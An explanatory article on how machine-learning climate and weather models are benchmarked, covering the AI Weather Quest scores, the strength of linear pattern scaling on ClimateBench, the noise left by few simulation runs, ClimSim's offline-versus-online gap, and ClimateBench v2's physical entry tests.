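Fₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in quintile k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. Climatology gives each quintile 20%. Suppose a forecast gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% from coldest to warmest, and the week falls in the warmest quintile. The RPS is 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.2025 + 0.49 = 0.765, compared with 1.20 for climatology, so the RPSS is 0.36. If the week falls in the coldest quintile instead, the RPSS is −0.47, so a team that is too confident can easily score worse than climatology.

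Five of the 13 entries that qualified in September–November 2025 beat climatology at both lead times, averaged over the three variables, and seven of 18 did so in December–February. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called MicroDuet led in both periods and at both lead times. MicroDuet, developed by Microsoft, Harvard and other institutions, uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and it significantly outperformed those forecasts on all three variables. ECMWF's own AIFShera, the best model that took no physics-based forecast as input, significantly outperformed them only for rainfall.

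MicroDuet was also compared with an average of the physics-based models of six forecasting centres. According to the winning team's own page, *AI Weather Quest*, MicroDuet was the only entry to beat that average on all three variables in December–February.

Simple corrections can go a long way at this range. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center, whose entry came second for days 19–25 and third for days 26–32, used no machine-learning training at all. The method subtracts the recent average error from ECMWF's temperature and pressure forecasts, derives probabilities using quintile boundaries from ERA5, and blends them with ECMWF's original probabilities. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) gives the RPSS for December–February:

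| Variable | Corrected, days 19–25 | ECMWF, days 19–25 | Corrected, days 26–32 | ECMWF, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

The highest of these scores is only 9% better than climatology. The largest gain is for rainfall, but the competition scores forecasts against a near-real-time version of ERA5, whose rainfall is unreliable. Some of that gain may therefore come from matching ERA5's rainfall more closely rather than from predicting actual rainfall better.

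The leaders changed in March–May 2026, when ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* named CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers. CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, had also entered a hybrid of physics-based forecasts and machine learning in the earlier periods. ECMWF (2026) counted more than 45 teams from over 20 countries by the end of the first year. It planned to add regional scores and forecasts of tropical storm days for the second year.

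The number of models that beat climatology grew over the year, and most of the growth came from new entrants, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026). Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive scores stayed fairly stable. Talib and colleagues had earlier taken the growth as a sign that teams were improving their systems. Scores were also especially high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves, so some of the better weeks may have been easier to predict.

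## Why did a linear method beat neural networks on ClimateBench?

The linear method won on temperature because local warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted, which leaves a neural network little else to learn. Noise probably explains much of its lead on rainfall. ClimateBench averages only three simulations per scenario, and networks can fit the remaining random fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions. In an experiment with a different climate model, a network overtook the linear method on regional rainfall once the training data averaged more than about six simulations. The linear method clearly lost on the difference between day and night temperatures.

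### One climate model and one unseen scenario

A climate model can take weeks on a supercomputer to simulate one emission scenario. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, estimate that five 250-year runs of one scenario would cost about $325,000 in rented computing. Modelling centres therefore simulate only a few scenarios. For other scenarios, researchers use emulators, which are statistical models trained to reproduce the climate model's output with much less computing.

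Watson-Parris, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *ClimateBench v1.0*, built the first benchmark for emulators that predict maps of several climate variables. All the simulations come from one climate model, the Norwegian NorESM2. For each year, an emulator receives the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850, that year's methane emissions, and maps of sulphur dioxide and black carbon emissions. It predicts four maps of 96 by 144 cells, each showing the change since pre-industrial times:

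- average temperature
- diurnal temperature range, the average gap between the day's highest and lowest temperatures
- average rainfall
- heavy rainfall, defined as the 90th percentile of daily totals.

NorESM2 was the only climate model that had run every experiment the benchmark needed. Watson-Parris and colleagues expected the best emulator of NorESM2 to do well on other climate models too, because they all represent the same physical system.

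The training data cover 753 simulated years. Three simulations span 1850–2014, one with all emissions, one with only greenhouse gases and one with only aerosols (fine particles such as sulphate and soot). Three more span 2015–2100 under a low, a high and a very high emission scenario. The test data cover 2080–2100 in a medium scenario, SSP2-4.5, which Watson-Parris and colleagues chose so that emulators would interpolate between the training scenarios rather than extrapolate beyond them.

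The benchmark has two error measures and a weighted total:

spatial error = √⟨(x̄ − ȳ)²⟩ / |⟨ȳ⟩|

global error = √[ average over years of (⟨x⟩ − ⟨y⟩)² ] / |⟨ȳ⟩|

total error = spatial error + 5 × global error

Here x is the prediction and y is the average of three NorESM2 runs that start from slightly different conditions. A bar means an average over the 21 test years, and angle brackets mean an area-weighted average over the globe. The spatial error therefore compares two maps of 21-year averages, while the global error compares global averages year by year.

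A spatial error above 1 is not necessarily a failure. If half the world becomes 0.3 mm a day wetter and the other half 0.2 mm a day drier, the global average change is only 0.05 mm a day, so a typical local error of 0.1 mm a day gives a spatial error of 2.

Watson-Parris and colleagues compared three learned emulators with a version of linear pattern scaling. The table gives their total errors:

| Emulator | Temperature | Diurnal range | Rainfall | Heavy rainfall |
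|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.478 | 22.6 | 4.05 | 4.70 |
| Random forest | 0.400 | 22.5 | 5.04 | 5.40 |
| Neural network (CNN-LSTM) | 0.327 | 16.8 | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Pattern scaling, given the true global temperature | 0.320 | 19.7 | 3.66 | 4.46 |

A Gaussian process predicts from the training examples whose inputs are most similar to the new input, and estimates its own uncertainty. The CNN-LSTM combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and uses the last ten years of emissions.

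Watson-Parris and colleagues judged the neural network best overall, but pattern scaling had the lowest spatial error on all four variables. For rainfall, its error was 2.01, compared with the network's 2.13. They did not count it as a competitor because it was given the test simulation's global temperature, which is part of what the methods were meant to predict. Later papers could therefore cite neural networks as the best methods on ClimateBench.

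The first version of ClimateBench tests only how closely an emulator reproduces NorESM2. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second version that also compares climate models with observations.

### How linear pattern scaling works

Climate scientists have used pattern scaling since at least 1990. It rests on the assumption that each place warms by a fixed multiple of the global average. Lütjens and colleagues removed the unfair advantage by predicting the global temperature from emissions as well. Their version has two steps:

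1. Fit one straight line that predicts the global temperature change from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions.
2. For each grid cell, fit another straight line that predicts the local change from the global temperature change.

Suppose the first line gives 0.45 °C of global warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the training data, an Arctic cell is 2.6 °C warmer when the globe is 1 °C warmer, 5.1 °C warmer at 2 °C and 10.1 °C warmer at 4 °C. The line through these points has a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of 0.1 °C.

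If emissions in a new scenario reach 4,000 billion tonnes, the predicted global warming is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 °C. The predicted warming in the Arctic cell is 2.5 × 1.8 + 0.1 = 4.6 °C. The method predicts rainfall the same way, using a separate slope. If the cell gains 0.08 mm a day for each degree of global warming, the prediction is an extra 0.14 mm a day.

The method needs only a slope and an intercept for each cell, a total of 27,648 numbers per variable. It leaves out methane and aerosols and uses the same slopes in every scenario.

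### Where it won and where it lost

Lütjens and colleagues compared their version with every emulator that had published ClimateBench scores. The strongest was ClimaX, a pretrained neural network with 108 million parameters:

| Variable | Spatial error, linear | Spatial error, ClimaX | Total error, linear | Total error, ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.284 | 0.297 |
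| Diurnal range | 8.02 | 6.69 | 18.8 | 10.7 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

Pattern scaling had the lowest spatial error of any emulator on three of the four variables. Its lead over ClimaX was about 8% for temperature, 15% for rainfall and 16% for heavy rainfall. It also did better than the 2022 version that had received the true global temperature, so access to the true temperature does not explain the method's success.

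Across the spatial, global and total errors for all four variables, pattern scaling and ClimaX each win six of the 12 comparisons. For rainfall, ClimaX has a lower global error (0.183 compared with 0.268), which gives it a slightly lower total error too. Its clearest win is on the diurnal temperature range, which depends strongly on aerosols, and pattern scaling uses no information about aerosols.

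Differences in implementation can be larger than the gap between these two methods. The CNN-LSTM had a total temperature error of 0.327 in the original paper, but 0.524 when ClimaX's developers rebuilt it. Its original developers had set its parameters by hand, without systematic tuning. A fair conclusion is that nobody had shown a neural network to be better than pattern scaling at mapping temperature or rainfall on this benchmark, though it remains possible that one could be.

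### How much noise three runs leave

The temperature result is unsurprising, since many earlier studies had found a nearly linear relation between emissions and warming. Rainfall responds less linearly, so Lütjens and colleagues looked for another reason the networks did worse. They suspected internal variability, the fluctuations a climate model produces on its own, such as El Niño or decades-long changes in the Atlantic.

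Two runs of the same scenario share the forced response, which is the change caused by emissions, but their internal fluctuations differ. Averaging several runs cancels part of the fluctuations. If the runs are independent, the noise in an average of m runs is

noise in the average = noise in one run / √m

Averaging three runs leaves 58% of the noise in a single run, averaging 12 leaves 29% and averaging 50 leaves 14%. Suppose the forced change in a cell is an extra 0.10 mm of rain a day, and a single run typically differs from it by 0.30 mm. The average of three runs will typically be off by 0.17 mm, so it could easily show a decrease in rain. With 50 runs, the typical error is 0.04 mm.

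In the ClimateBench averages, temperatures around Greenland and Iceland still fluctuate by up to 1.5 °C. The test maps also average over 21 years, which removes much of the year-to-year variation but not the slower fluctuations.

This noise limits how low the scores can go. Watson-Parris and colleagues give the standard deviation between the three test runs as 1.35 for rainfall, on the same scale as the spatial error. The noise in the average of the three runs is therefore roughly 1.35/√3 = 0.78, so an emulator that predicted the forced response perfectly would score about 0.78 instead of zero. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three runs, but it is more than twice the gap between ClimaX and pattern scaling.

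Noise in the test maps affects every emulator. Noise in the training data does more harm to flexible ones, because they can fit it. The expected squared error of a method, measured against the forced response, has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets, for instance because the method draws a straight line through a curve. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. In an invented example, a linear method has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 3/m, while a network has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 15/m:

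| Runs averaged | Linear method | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

The network represents the true relation better in this example, yet it loses when there are only three runs.

Lütjens and colleagues found this pattern in an artificial climate for which they knew the forced response exactly. They simulated temperature at one place with random fluctuations, and made a second variable depend on the square of temperature. For each number of runs, they fitted a straight line and a small neural network to 2,000 random training sets. With two runs, most of the network's error was variance, because it fitted fluctuations lasting decades even though they had tuned it on separate validation data and used standard methods against overfitting. At about three runs, the network became more accurate than the line.

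### The experiment with 50 runs

NorESM2 has too few runs to test the explanation on ClimateBench, so Lütjens and colleagues used MPI-ESM1.2-LR, a German climate model with 50 runs for each scenario. For each ensemble size, they drew 20 random groups of runs and averaged the runs in each group. They trained pattern scaling and a CNN-LSTM on each group's average, training the network from 20 random starting points each time. They always tested against the average of all 50 runs for SSP2-4.5 in 2080–2100, which is close to the forced response.

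For regional rainfall, pattern scaling did better with three runs, as on ClimateBench. The methods were about equal with six, and the network did better with more. For temperature, pattern scaling stayed ahead at every ensemble size. With all 50 runs, the errors were:

| Error | Pattern scaling | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Regional temperature (°C) | 0.099 | 0.135 |
| Global temperature (°C) | 0.027 | 0.068 |
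| Regional rainfall (mm a day) | 0.0785 | 0.0748 |
| Global rainfall (mm a day) | 0.0152 | 0.0152 |

The network's final lead on regional rainfall is only about 5%, and some of that could come from leakage. Lütjens and colleagues stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving, which gave it an advantage. This makes the temperature result more convincing, because the linear method did better there despite the network's advantage.

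The network beat pattern scaling on rainfall in at least one group of three runs, so a different set of three NorESM2 runs might also have reversed the ClimateBench rainfall ranking.

The experiment is good evidence that the number of runs can change which method looks best. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause of the ClimateBench result, because it used a different climate model and the only network tested was the CNN-LSTM, with its original, untuned settings. ClimaX was not tested, and it might overtake pattern scaling at another ensemble size or might never do so.

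### Better baselines, more runs and harder targets

The most direct lesson for benchmark designers is to include the simple method that specialists already use and give it the same inputs as the other methods. Watson-Parris and colleagues did include pattern scaling, but they gave it global temperature as an input, which made the comparison easy to dismiss.

Research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow has had a similar problem. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed this work and reported in 2024 that most papers claiming to beat standard numerical methods had compared their models with weak baselines. A new model can look fast, for example, if it is compared with an inefficient solver or one set to be far more accurate than necessary.

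Neural networks may also be the wrong first choice when data are scarce. Watson-Parris and colleagues note that deep learning usually needs tens of thousands of examples, while ClimateBench has only about 500 years of realistic climate, and many of those years are nearly alike. On Stevenson and colleagues' exoplanet benchmark, which has at most 1,527 training simulations, Gaussian processes did better than several kinds of neural network.

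More runs per scenario would make rankings more reliable, but they take a lot of computing time. Halving the noise that remains after averaging three runs takes 12 runs. When Lütjens and colleagues looked for climate models with at least 30 runs of each main scenario, completed by the end of 2022, they found only three. Averaging over decades takes less computing time, but even a 30-year average of a single run can contain too much internal variability. Lütjens and colleagues also suggest holding out each scenario in turn, so that a ranking doesn't depend on a single test scenario.

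The choice of targets matters as much as the number of runs. Annual averages under a medium scenario suit pattern scaling because the changes are fairly smooth and lie between those in the training data. Neural networks have more room to improve on pattern scaling where the linear assumption is known to fail, such as for daily extremes, abrupt changes, regional effects of aerosols, or scenarios in which temperature peaks and then falls.

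ClimateBench already contains one such case, a version of SSP2-4.5 in which only aerosols change. A regression on carbon dioxide alone would predict the same climate every year. The original learned emulators also had much larger errors in this case, with total temperature errors of 7.2 to 13.2, compared with 0.33 to 0.48 on the main test. Part of that increase arises because the error is divided by a much smaller temperature change.

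### ClimateSet and ClimateSuite

Two later datasets test whether an emulator that does well on NorESM2 also does well on other climate models. For *ClimateSet*, Kaltenborn, Lange and colleagues (2023) collected monthly temperature and rainfall from 36 climate models. They trained emulators separately on 15 of these models and again held out SSP2-4.5.

Kaltenborn and colleagues' temperature results for six climate models cast doubt on the expectation that one climate model would be enough to compare emulators. On NorESM2, a ConvLSTM similar to ClimateBench's original network beat ClimaX, but ClimaX did better on several of the other climate models. A U-Net, included as a simple baseline with little tuning, had the lowest error on all six. The ranking also depends on training, since ClimaX overtook the U-Net on most climate models when they trained ClimaX differently.

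ClimateSet does not solve the noise problem. Its experiments used one run per climate model, which leaves about 1.7 times as much noise as an average of three runs. Kaltenborn and colleagues also chose their validation data at random from the training scenarios, which can hide overfitting to slow fluctuations. They did not test pattern scaling, and Lütjens and colleagues could not add that comparison because ClimateSet's results were not reproducible when they wrote.

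Irvin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation*, introduced ClimateSuite, which has fewer climate models than ClimateSet but more runs. It contains 33,739 simulated years from ten models, about three times as many years as ClimateSet. Irvin and colleagues also built an emulator called SPF, which generates several possible climates for the same emissions and is meant to reproduce internal variability as well as the forced response. They score it with both RMSE and the CRPS.

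Pretraining on ClimateSuite helped moderately, lowering the RMSE of a 600-million-parameter SPF on annual ClimateBench data from 0.523 to 0.491. Without pretraining, this model did worse on the small ClimateBench dataset than a 200-million-parameter version, which had an RMSE of 0.511.

Irvin and colleagues compared SPF with ClimaX, U-Nets and other generative models, but not with pattern scaling. Readers can't compare SPF's scores with the pattern scaling scores from Lütjens and colleagues, because the two papers used different training scenarios and error measures. It is therefore unclear whether SPF predicts annual temperature better than a straight line fitted in each grid cell.

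ClimateSuite does include a test that pattern scaling based on carbon dioxide cannot pass. Some of its simulations include stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. These simulations use the same emissions as SSP2-4.5, so a regression on carbon dioxide would predict the same warming with or without the particles. Irvin and colleagues trained on injection simulations from an American climate model and tested on one from a British model, UKESM1. SPF had an RMSE of 0.727, compared with 0.883 for a U-Net of the same size. A fair linear baseline would need the amount of aerosol as a second input, and Irvin and colleagues did not test one.

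## Does a high score on ClimSim carry over to a running climate model?

A high score on ClimSim carries over only partly to a running climate model. ClimSim is a benchmark for neural networks that replace a climate model's treatment of clouds and storms. Networks based on the winning entries in a 2024 competition mostly ran stably inside the climate model, and some were more accurate than any before them. But small differences in test score did not predict which networks would do well in the climate model. When researchers added inputs that improve every architecture's test scores, the architecture with the best scores crashed the model within ten simulated days.

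### Why climate models need a substitute for clouds

A network trained on ClimSim replaces only the small-scale processes in a climate model, not the whole model as the emulators in ClimateBench do. The rest of the model still solves the equations for large-scale winds, and researchers call the combination a hybrid model.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, typically 80 to 200 km wide, and most clouds are far smaller than that. According to Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ClimSim-Online*, representing cloud formation accurately would take cells of 100 metres or less and about a million times more computing power. Modellers therefore use a parameterization, a formula that estimates the average effect of small-scale processes on a column from its temperature, humidity and wind. For example, it might estimate how much a storm warms the upper layers and how much rain reaches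 the ground. These formulas are crude. The competition's organisers, in LEAP's *ClimSim Kaggle Competition*, name the response of clouds to warming as a leading source of uncertainty in long-term projections. (LEAP is a US research centre for machine learning and climate physics.)

Another method, which takes more computing, is to run a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column, as the American model E3SM-MMF does. In its low-resolution version, each embedded simulation is a row of 64 narrow columns 2 km apart. Every 20 simulated minutes, the host model gives each simulation the conditions in its large column and gets back the average changes in temperature, moisture, cloud and wind. A network can learn to predict these changes from the same conditions with much less computing.

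### Offline and online tests

In an offline test, the network receives stored data on the conditions in one column at one moment, and researchers compare its output with that of the embedded simulation. Every input comes from the stored data, so the network's errors don't affect its later inputs.

In an online test, the network runs inside the climate model, and each time step has four stages:

1. The host model calculates the large-scale winds and what they carry.
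2. The network predicts how clouds, storms and radiation change each column, and the model applies those changes.
3. The model exchanges heat and water with the land and ocean, and calculates the remaining processes.
4. The result becomes the input for the next step.

A simulated year has 26,280 steps, so small errors can build up. Suppose a network warms one layer by 0.001 °C too much at every step, and the true change per step has a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. The bias lowers the offline R² by only 0.0004. Online, it would warm the layer by 26 °C in a year if nothing opposed it. In practice, a warmer layer usually loses more heat, so its temperature may settle at a wrong value instead. Errors can also push the atmosphere into conditions that the training data don't contain. The network's predictions may then worsen until the simulation crashes.

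### The data and the score

Yu and colleagues built ClimSim by running E3SM-MMF for ten simulated years and saving the inputs and outputs of the embedded simulations. The high-resolution dataset has 21,600 columns, 72 steps a day and 3,650 days, for a total of about 5.7 billion input–output pairs. A low-resolution version has 384 columns and about 100 million pairs, and a third dataset is from a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. Each pair has up to 617 input values and 368 output values, most of them for one of 60 heights.

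The first seven years are for training, the eighth is for validation and the last two are for testing. A one-month gap before the test years keeps the network from training on nearly the same weather it is tested on. The test is still easy in other respects, because every test column is at a location that also supplied training data, and sea surface temperatures follow the same annual cycle every year.

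The main metrics are the mean absolute error and R². Yu and colleagues calculated R² separately at each location and height and then averaged it, which causes trouble where the true values hardly vary. If rainfall in a desert has a standard deviation of 0.01 mm a day and a network is typically off by 0.1 mm, its R² there is 1 − (0.1/0.01)² = −99, though the error is trivial. A few such places can dominate a global average, and they probably explain these results for rain:

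| Network | Mean absolute error (W/m²) | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 0.08 |
| Simple layered network | 34.3 | −38.7 |
| U-Net | 32.6 | −0.92 |

The errors are in units of energy, so readers can compare them with errors in heating. The convolutional network has the best R² and the largest error of the three. Another simple network had nearly the same error as the one in the table, 33.9, but an R² of −1.5. Yu and colleagues left out R² for snow and for changes in moisture because both hardly vary in parts of the atmosphere.

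*ClimSim-Online* added software for running a trained network inside E3SM-MMF, even on a laptop. Its first results gave some reason to trust offline scores. Zeyuan Hu and colleagues compared three simple networks with three U-Nets, which had higher offline R² for every variable. All three simple networks crashed the climate model within two months, while all three U-Nets completed a one-year run.

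The U-Nets' errors still grew after a few months, as the simulations produced unrealistic clouds that were absent from the training data. Hu and colleagues then imposed physical limits, such as no ice cloud above 0 °C and no liquid cloud below −20 °C. In the improved U-Net, which also received information from earlier time steps, the temperature error levelled off at around 2 °C.

### A competition scored offline

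In the summer of 2024, ClimSim's developers held a three-month contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. About 700 teams submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions for a share of $50,000. They competed only on the offline task, which was scored by R² averaged over all output variables. Hundreds of teams outscored Hu's U-Net.

Part of the winners' lead may have come from a rule for liquid cloud in the stratosphere, the dry layer above most weather. There is so little liquid cloud there that networks could not predict its changes, and the U-Net's R² was negative. Competitors came to use a formula instead:

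rate of change = −q / 1200

In this formula, q is the amount of liquid cloud already present. A time step lasts 1,200 seconds, so the formula removes all the liquid cloud in one step. Suppose a benchmark score is the average of the scores for 368 outputs, and such a rule raises ten of those scores from −1 to 0.9. The average rises by 19/368, or about 0.05, although the network has not improved at predicting storms.

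The rule is physically sensible, since liquid cloud should not last in the stratosphere, and Hu's limits also restrict cloud there. But the teams put effort into a weakness they had found in the metric, which counted every output, including ones with almost no effect on the climate.

### Ninety networks inside the climate model

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, tested whether ideas that raised the offline score also helped online. They took one architecture from each of the top five teams, plus Hu's U-Net, and trained each of the six in five configurations. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, for a total of 90 networks.

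The standard configuration used the inputs available to the competitors. Two others changed how the network was trained. One also had it predict its own error, and the other also penalised errors in the difference between values at neighbouring heights. A fourth supplied the same inputs scaled in three different ways. The fifth added new inputs: latitude, the heat and moisture that large-scale winds bring into the column, and the changes that clouds and storms caused in the previous two time steps.

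All 90 networks used Hu's limits on clouds and the same training settings. Once single networks were compared using the same preprocessing, the winners' offline lead over the U-Net nearly vanished. The Squeezeformer, a speech-recognition design used by the first-place team, still scored best on every variable. The third-place team's Pao Model scored worst.

This comparison may be slightly unfair to the winners, whose architectures had to use common settings instead of their own. It also leaves out the winning entries themselves, which often averaged several very different networks. All 90 networks shared a cloud bias that the top two teams' predictions lacked, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the limits on clouds caused it.

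They then ran each network in low-resolution E3SM-MMF for up to five simulated years. The reference was the original model with its embedded simulations, so the results measure how well the networks imitate E3SM-MMF, not how well they reproduce the real climate. The table compares the standard inputs with the extra ones, which improved the offline scores of all six architectures:

| Architecture | Place in competition | Online, standard inputs | Online, extra inputs |
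|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezeformer | 1 | Stable | Crashed within ten days |
| Pure ResLSTM | 2 | Stable | Errors varied more between seeds |
| Pao Model | 3 | Stable | Only one of three runs finished |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | Severe temperature drift | Lowest temperature error of all |
| Encoder-Decoder LSTM | 5 | Stable | Errors varied more between seeds |
| U-Net | (baseline) | Stable | Stable |

A plausible reason for the crashes is that the extra inputs include recent changes caused by clouds and storms. These come from the original simulation in the offline test and are always correct, but online they come from the network, so its mistakes return as inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same inputs stopped ConvNeXt from crashing. Lin and colleagues note that the Squeezeformer and the Pao Model both contain transformer layers, which can link distant heights in a column, and ask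 whether such layers learn unphysical links that fail online.

Scaling the inputs in three ways also helped offline, especially for high cloud, but it was even more harmful online, where every run with the U-Net, ConvNeXt or Pao Model drifted badly or crashed. Only the two architectures without convolutional layers avoided these problems. Across all five configurations, roughly 70 of the 90 runs stayed stable.

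The clearest evidence that the offline score misses something comes from networks that differed only in their seed. Their R² was almost identical, yet one Pao Model crashed in its fourth year while the other two with the same configuration kept running. A Pure ResLSTM crashed in its fifth year, so a one-year test would have missed both crashes. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) reports a similar failure in ICON, a German climate model. An early network for cloud processes crashed after about 1.3 simulated years, during which the tropics became steadily too warm and the high latitudes too cold. Later versions, trained on more data, all stayed stable in simulations of several years or a decade.

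### Better on single variables, but not on all

For the runs that lasted five years, Lin and colleagues averaged each variable over the whole period at every location and height. They then calculated the RMSE between these averages and those of the original model, weighted by area and air pressure. The best run for each variable improved on Hu's best earlier result:

| Variable | Reduction in error |
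|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.1% |
| Moisture | 8.0% |
| Liquid cloud | 20.2% |
| Ice cloud | 17.6% |
| East–west wind | 12.9% |
| North–south wind | 20.3% |

No single run beat the earlier results on all of these variables. The percentages probably also overstate what a new run would achieve, because each comes from the best of up to 90 runs, chosen by the same error that the table reports. Part of that error depends on the seed.

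The evidence that a competitor's architecture helped is strongest for liquid cloud, where five of the seven runs that beat the earlier result used the Encoder-Decoder LSTM. For moisture, only one run in 90 beat the earlier result, and it used the old U-Net architecture with the first-place team's idea of having the model predict its own error.

All the networks shared some errors, regardless of architecture. Offline, they made the tropical air too moist near the surface and too dry higher up, and the bias grew with the amount of rain. Online, they left too little water vapour in the tropical atmosphere. They also underestimated extreme rain, though the extra inputs partly corrected this.

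A small average bias barely lowers R², as the earlier example of 0.001 °C per step shows. Lin and colleagues suggest penalising such biases directly during training. Missing information may be another cause. The embedded simulations carry the shape and position of their clouds from one step to the next, but ClimSim keeps only averages over each column, so even a perfect network would lack some of the information that affects the next step.

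### Did the competition help?

Lin and colleagues conclude that progress in the offline contest carried over, because ideas from it led to lower online errors. That seems right for particular variables. They recommend the Encoder-Decoder LSTM as a baseline for future work because it is fast and has fairly low errors. It came from the fifth-place team, so a developer who had adopted the winner's architecture would have missed it.

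The competition deserves less credit for stability, because all 90 networks used cloud limits that Hu and colleagues had developed separately, and the U-Net was also stable with the standard inputs. The study has no matching runs without the limits, so it can't show how stable the competitors' designs would have been on their own.

The simple networks that crashed within two months suggest that the offline score is useful for rejecting weak networks, but it is a poor way to choose among strong ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds per combination are also too few to rank the architectures reliably online.

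Scoring a large contest offline makes sense because it takes far less computing time. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Lin and colleagues put the online simulations at about 3,833 GPU hours and the offline predictions at less than ten (GPUs are the processors that run most neural networks). At about 43 hours per run, testing 10,000 submissions online would take more than 400,000 hours. Organisers could reasonably rank all entries offline and then run a few dozen finalists in the climate model, with several seeds each.

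### The same problem in an ocean model

Ocean models have to approximate eddies, swirling currents that are often too small for their grids. In 2023 Andrew Ross and colleagues reported tests of 148 such approximations, called parameterizations, in a simplified two-layer ocean. The 105 that were neural networks learned from a simulation with cells about 4 km wide, and had to supply the effects that a model with 16 km cells leaves out.

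Nearly all the networks had an offline R² above 0.8. For the online test, Ross and colleagues used a skill score whose reference was the coarse model without any parameterization:

similarity = 1 − (distance of the parameterized model from the fine model / distance of the coarse model from the fine model)

A score of 1 means the parameterized model matches the statistics of the fine simulation, such as the energy of its eddies at each size. A negative score means the parameterization made the coarse model worse.

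Whether R² predicted this score depended on how they had prepared the training data. They tried three ways of averaging the fine simulation onto the coarse grid. With one, networks with a higher R² generally did better online, but with the other two, the relation was weak or negative. A traditional formula did well online despite doing much worse than the networks offline.

All the networks ran stably, probably because Ross and colleagues had built in a physical constraint that kept them from changing the ocean's total rotation. So a parameterization can run stably and still make the simulated ocean less realistic. The averaging problem does not explain ClimSim's results, however, because E3SM-MMF already averages its embedded simulations when it runs.

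Ross and colleagues also moved the networks from an ocean of scattered eddies to one with long, narrow jets. Online, the networks made the jets less realistic than they were in the coarse model alone. A learned equation that the team had edited by hand still improved the simulation.

ClimSim can't test for this kind of failure because all its data come from one climate. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) points out that neither ClimSim's offline evaluation nor its online one covers a change in conditions. A stable five-year run with present-day sea temperatures is therefore weak evidence that a network would handle clouds correctly in a warmer world. The paper finds that a network's performance on seasons left out of training can be a useful guide to how it will perform in a changed climate, if the change is large enough.

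## How can climate projections be scored before the future arrives?

Nobody can check a projection for 2050 yet, so researchers instead score climate models on basic physics, observations since 2015, past climates, and how well a learned model predicts the future simulated by another climate model. ClimateBench version 2, published in October 2026, combines all of these tests. It can expose models with serious faults, but nobody has shown that the models with the highest scores will be the most accurate for 2050.

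The first version of ClimateBench scored emulators of a single climate model. Watson-Parris and colleagues designed the second to score climate models themselves, whether built from physical equations, trained on data or both. The target is the change in regional temperature and rainfall by 2050, relative to 1995–2014, for a given path of emissions. The team chose 2050 because, for many variables and regions, disagreement between models by then adds more uncertainty than natural fluctuations or the choice of emission scenario.

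Even after the wait, projections are hard to score because the real climate runs only once, whereas a modelling centre can simulate the same decade 50 times and average out the El Niños. Suppose emissions alone would have warmed the world by 0.50 °C over some period, and natural fluctuations typically shift the observed figure by 0.07 °C. Model A predicts 0.52 °C and model B predicts 0.62 °C. If the fluctuations add more than 0.07 °C, which has about a one-in-six chance of happening, B will look better than A. For this reason, Watson-Parris and colleagues don't rank models on any single global number, such as the warming since 2014. They use such numbers only to flag models that are inconsistent with the observed warming.

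### Physical tests for entry

A model has to pass a set of physical tests before it receives any scores. Of the 16 tests, 14 are required. Some of the required ones are:

| Test | Simulation | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Energy balance | Pre-industrial climate | Energy entering and leaving the planet differs by less than 0.5 W/m² and hardly drifts |
| Water balance | Pre-industrial climate | Rain and snow match evaporation to within 0.05 mm a day |
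| Land and ocean | Carbon dioxide quadrupled | Land warms 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as ocean |
| Arctic | Carbon dioxide quadrupled | The Arctic warms at least 1.5 times as much as the globe |
| Climate sensitivity | Carbon dioxide quadrupled | 1 to 7 °C |
| Aerosols | 1850 to the present, with only aerosols changing | A net cooling, from a forcing of −2.0 to −0.5 W/m² |

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The accepted range is deliberately wide, so this test rules out only models whose response is badly wrong. Watson-Parris and colleagues based the test limits on physical reasoning and observations rather than current models' performance, so some established climate models fail, notably on energy balance and aerosols. Many of these failures reflect known model faults, but for some tests it is unclear whether the model or the limit is wrong.

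Few existing models can take the whole entry test. Watson-Parris and colleagues examined 60 models from CMIP6, the sixth phase of CMIP. Only 12 had run the aerosol simulation, eight had run the one that isolates the immediate effect of carbon dioxide, and seven supplied every required input, so nobody knows what share of current climate models would pass. The published example scores cover 24 CMIP6 models, and at least 17 of those can't have completed the entry test, so these scores were published without applying the rule that a model must pass before it is scored.

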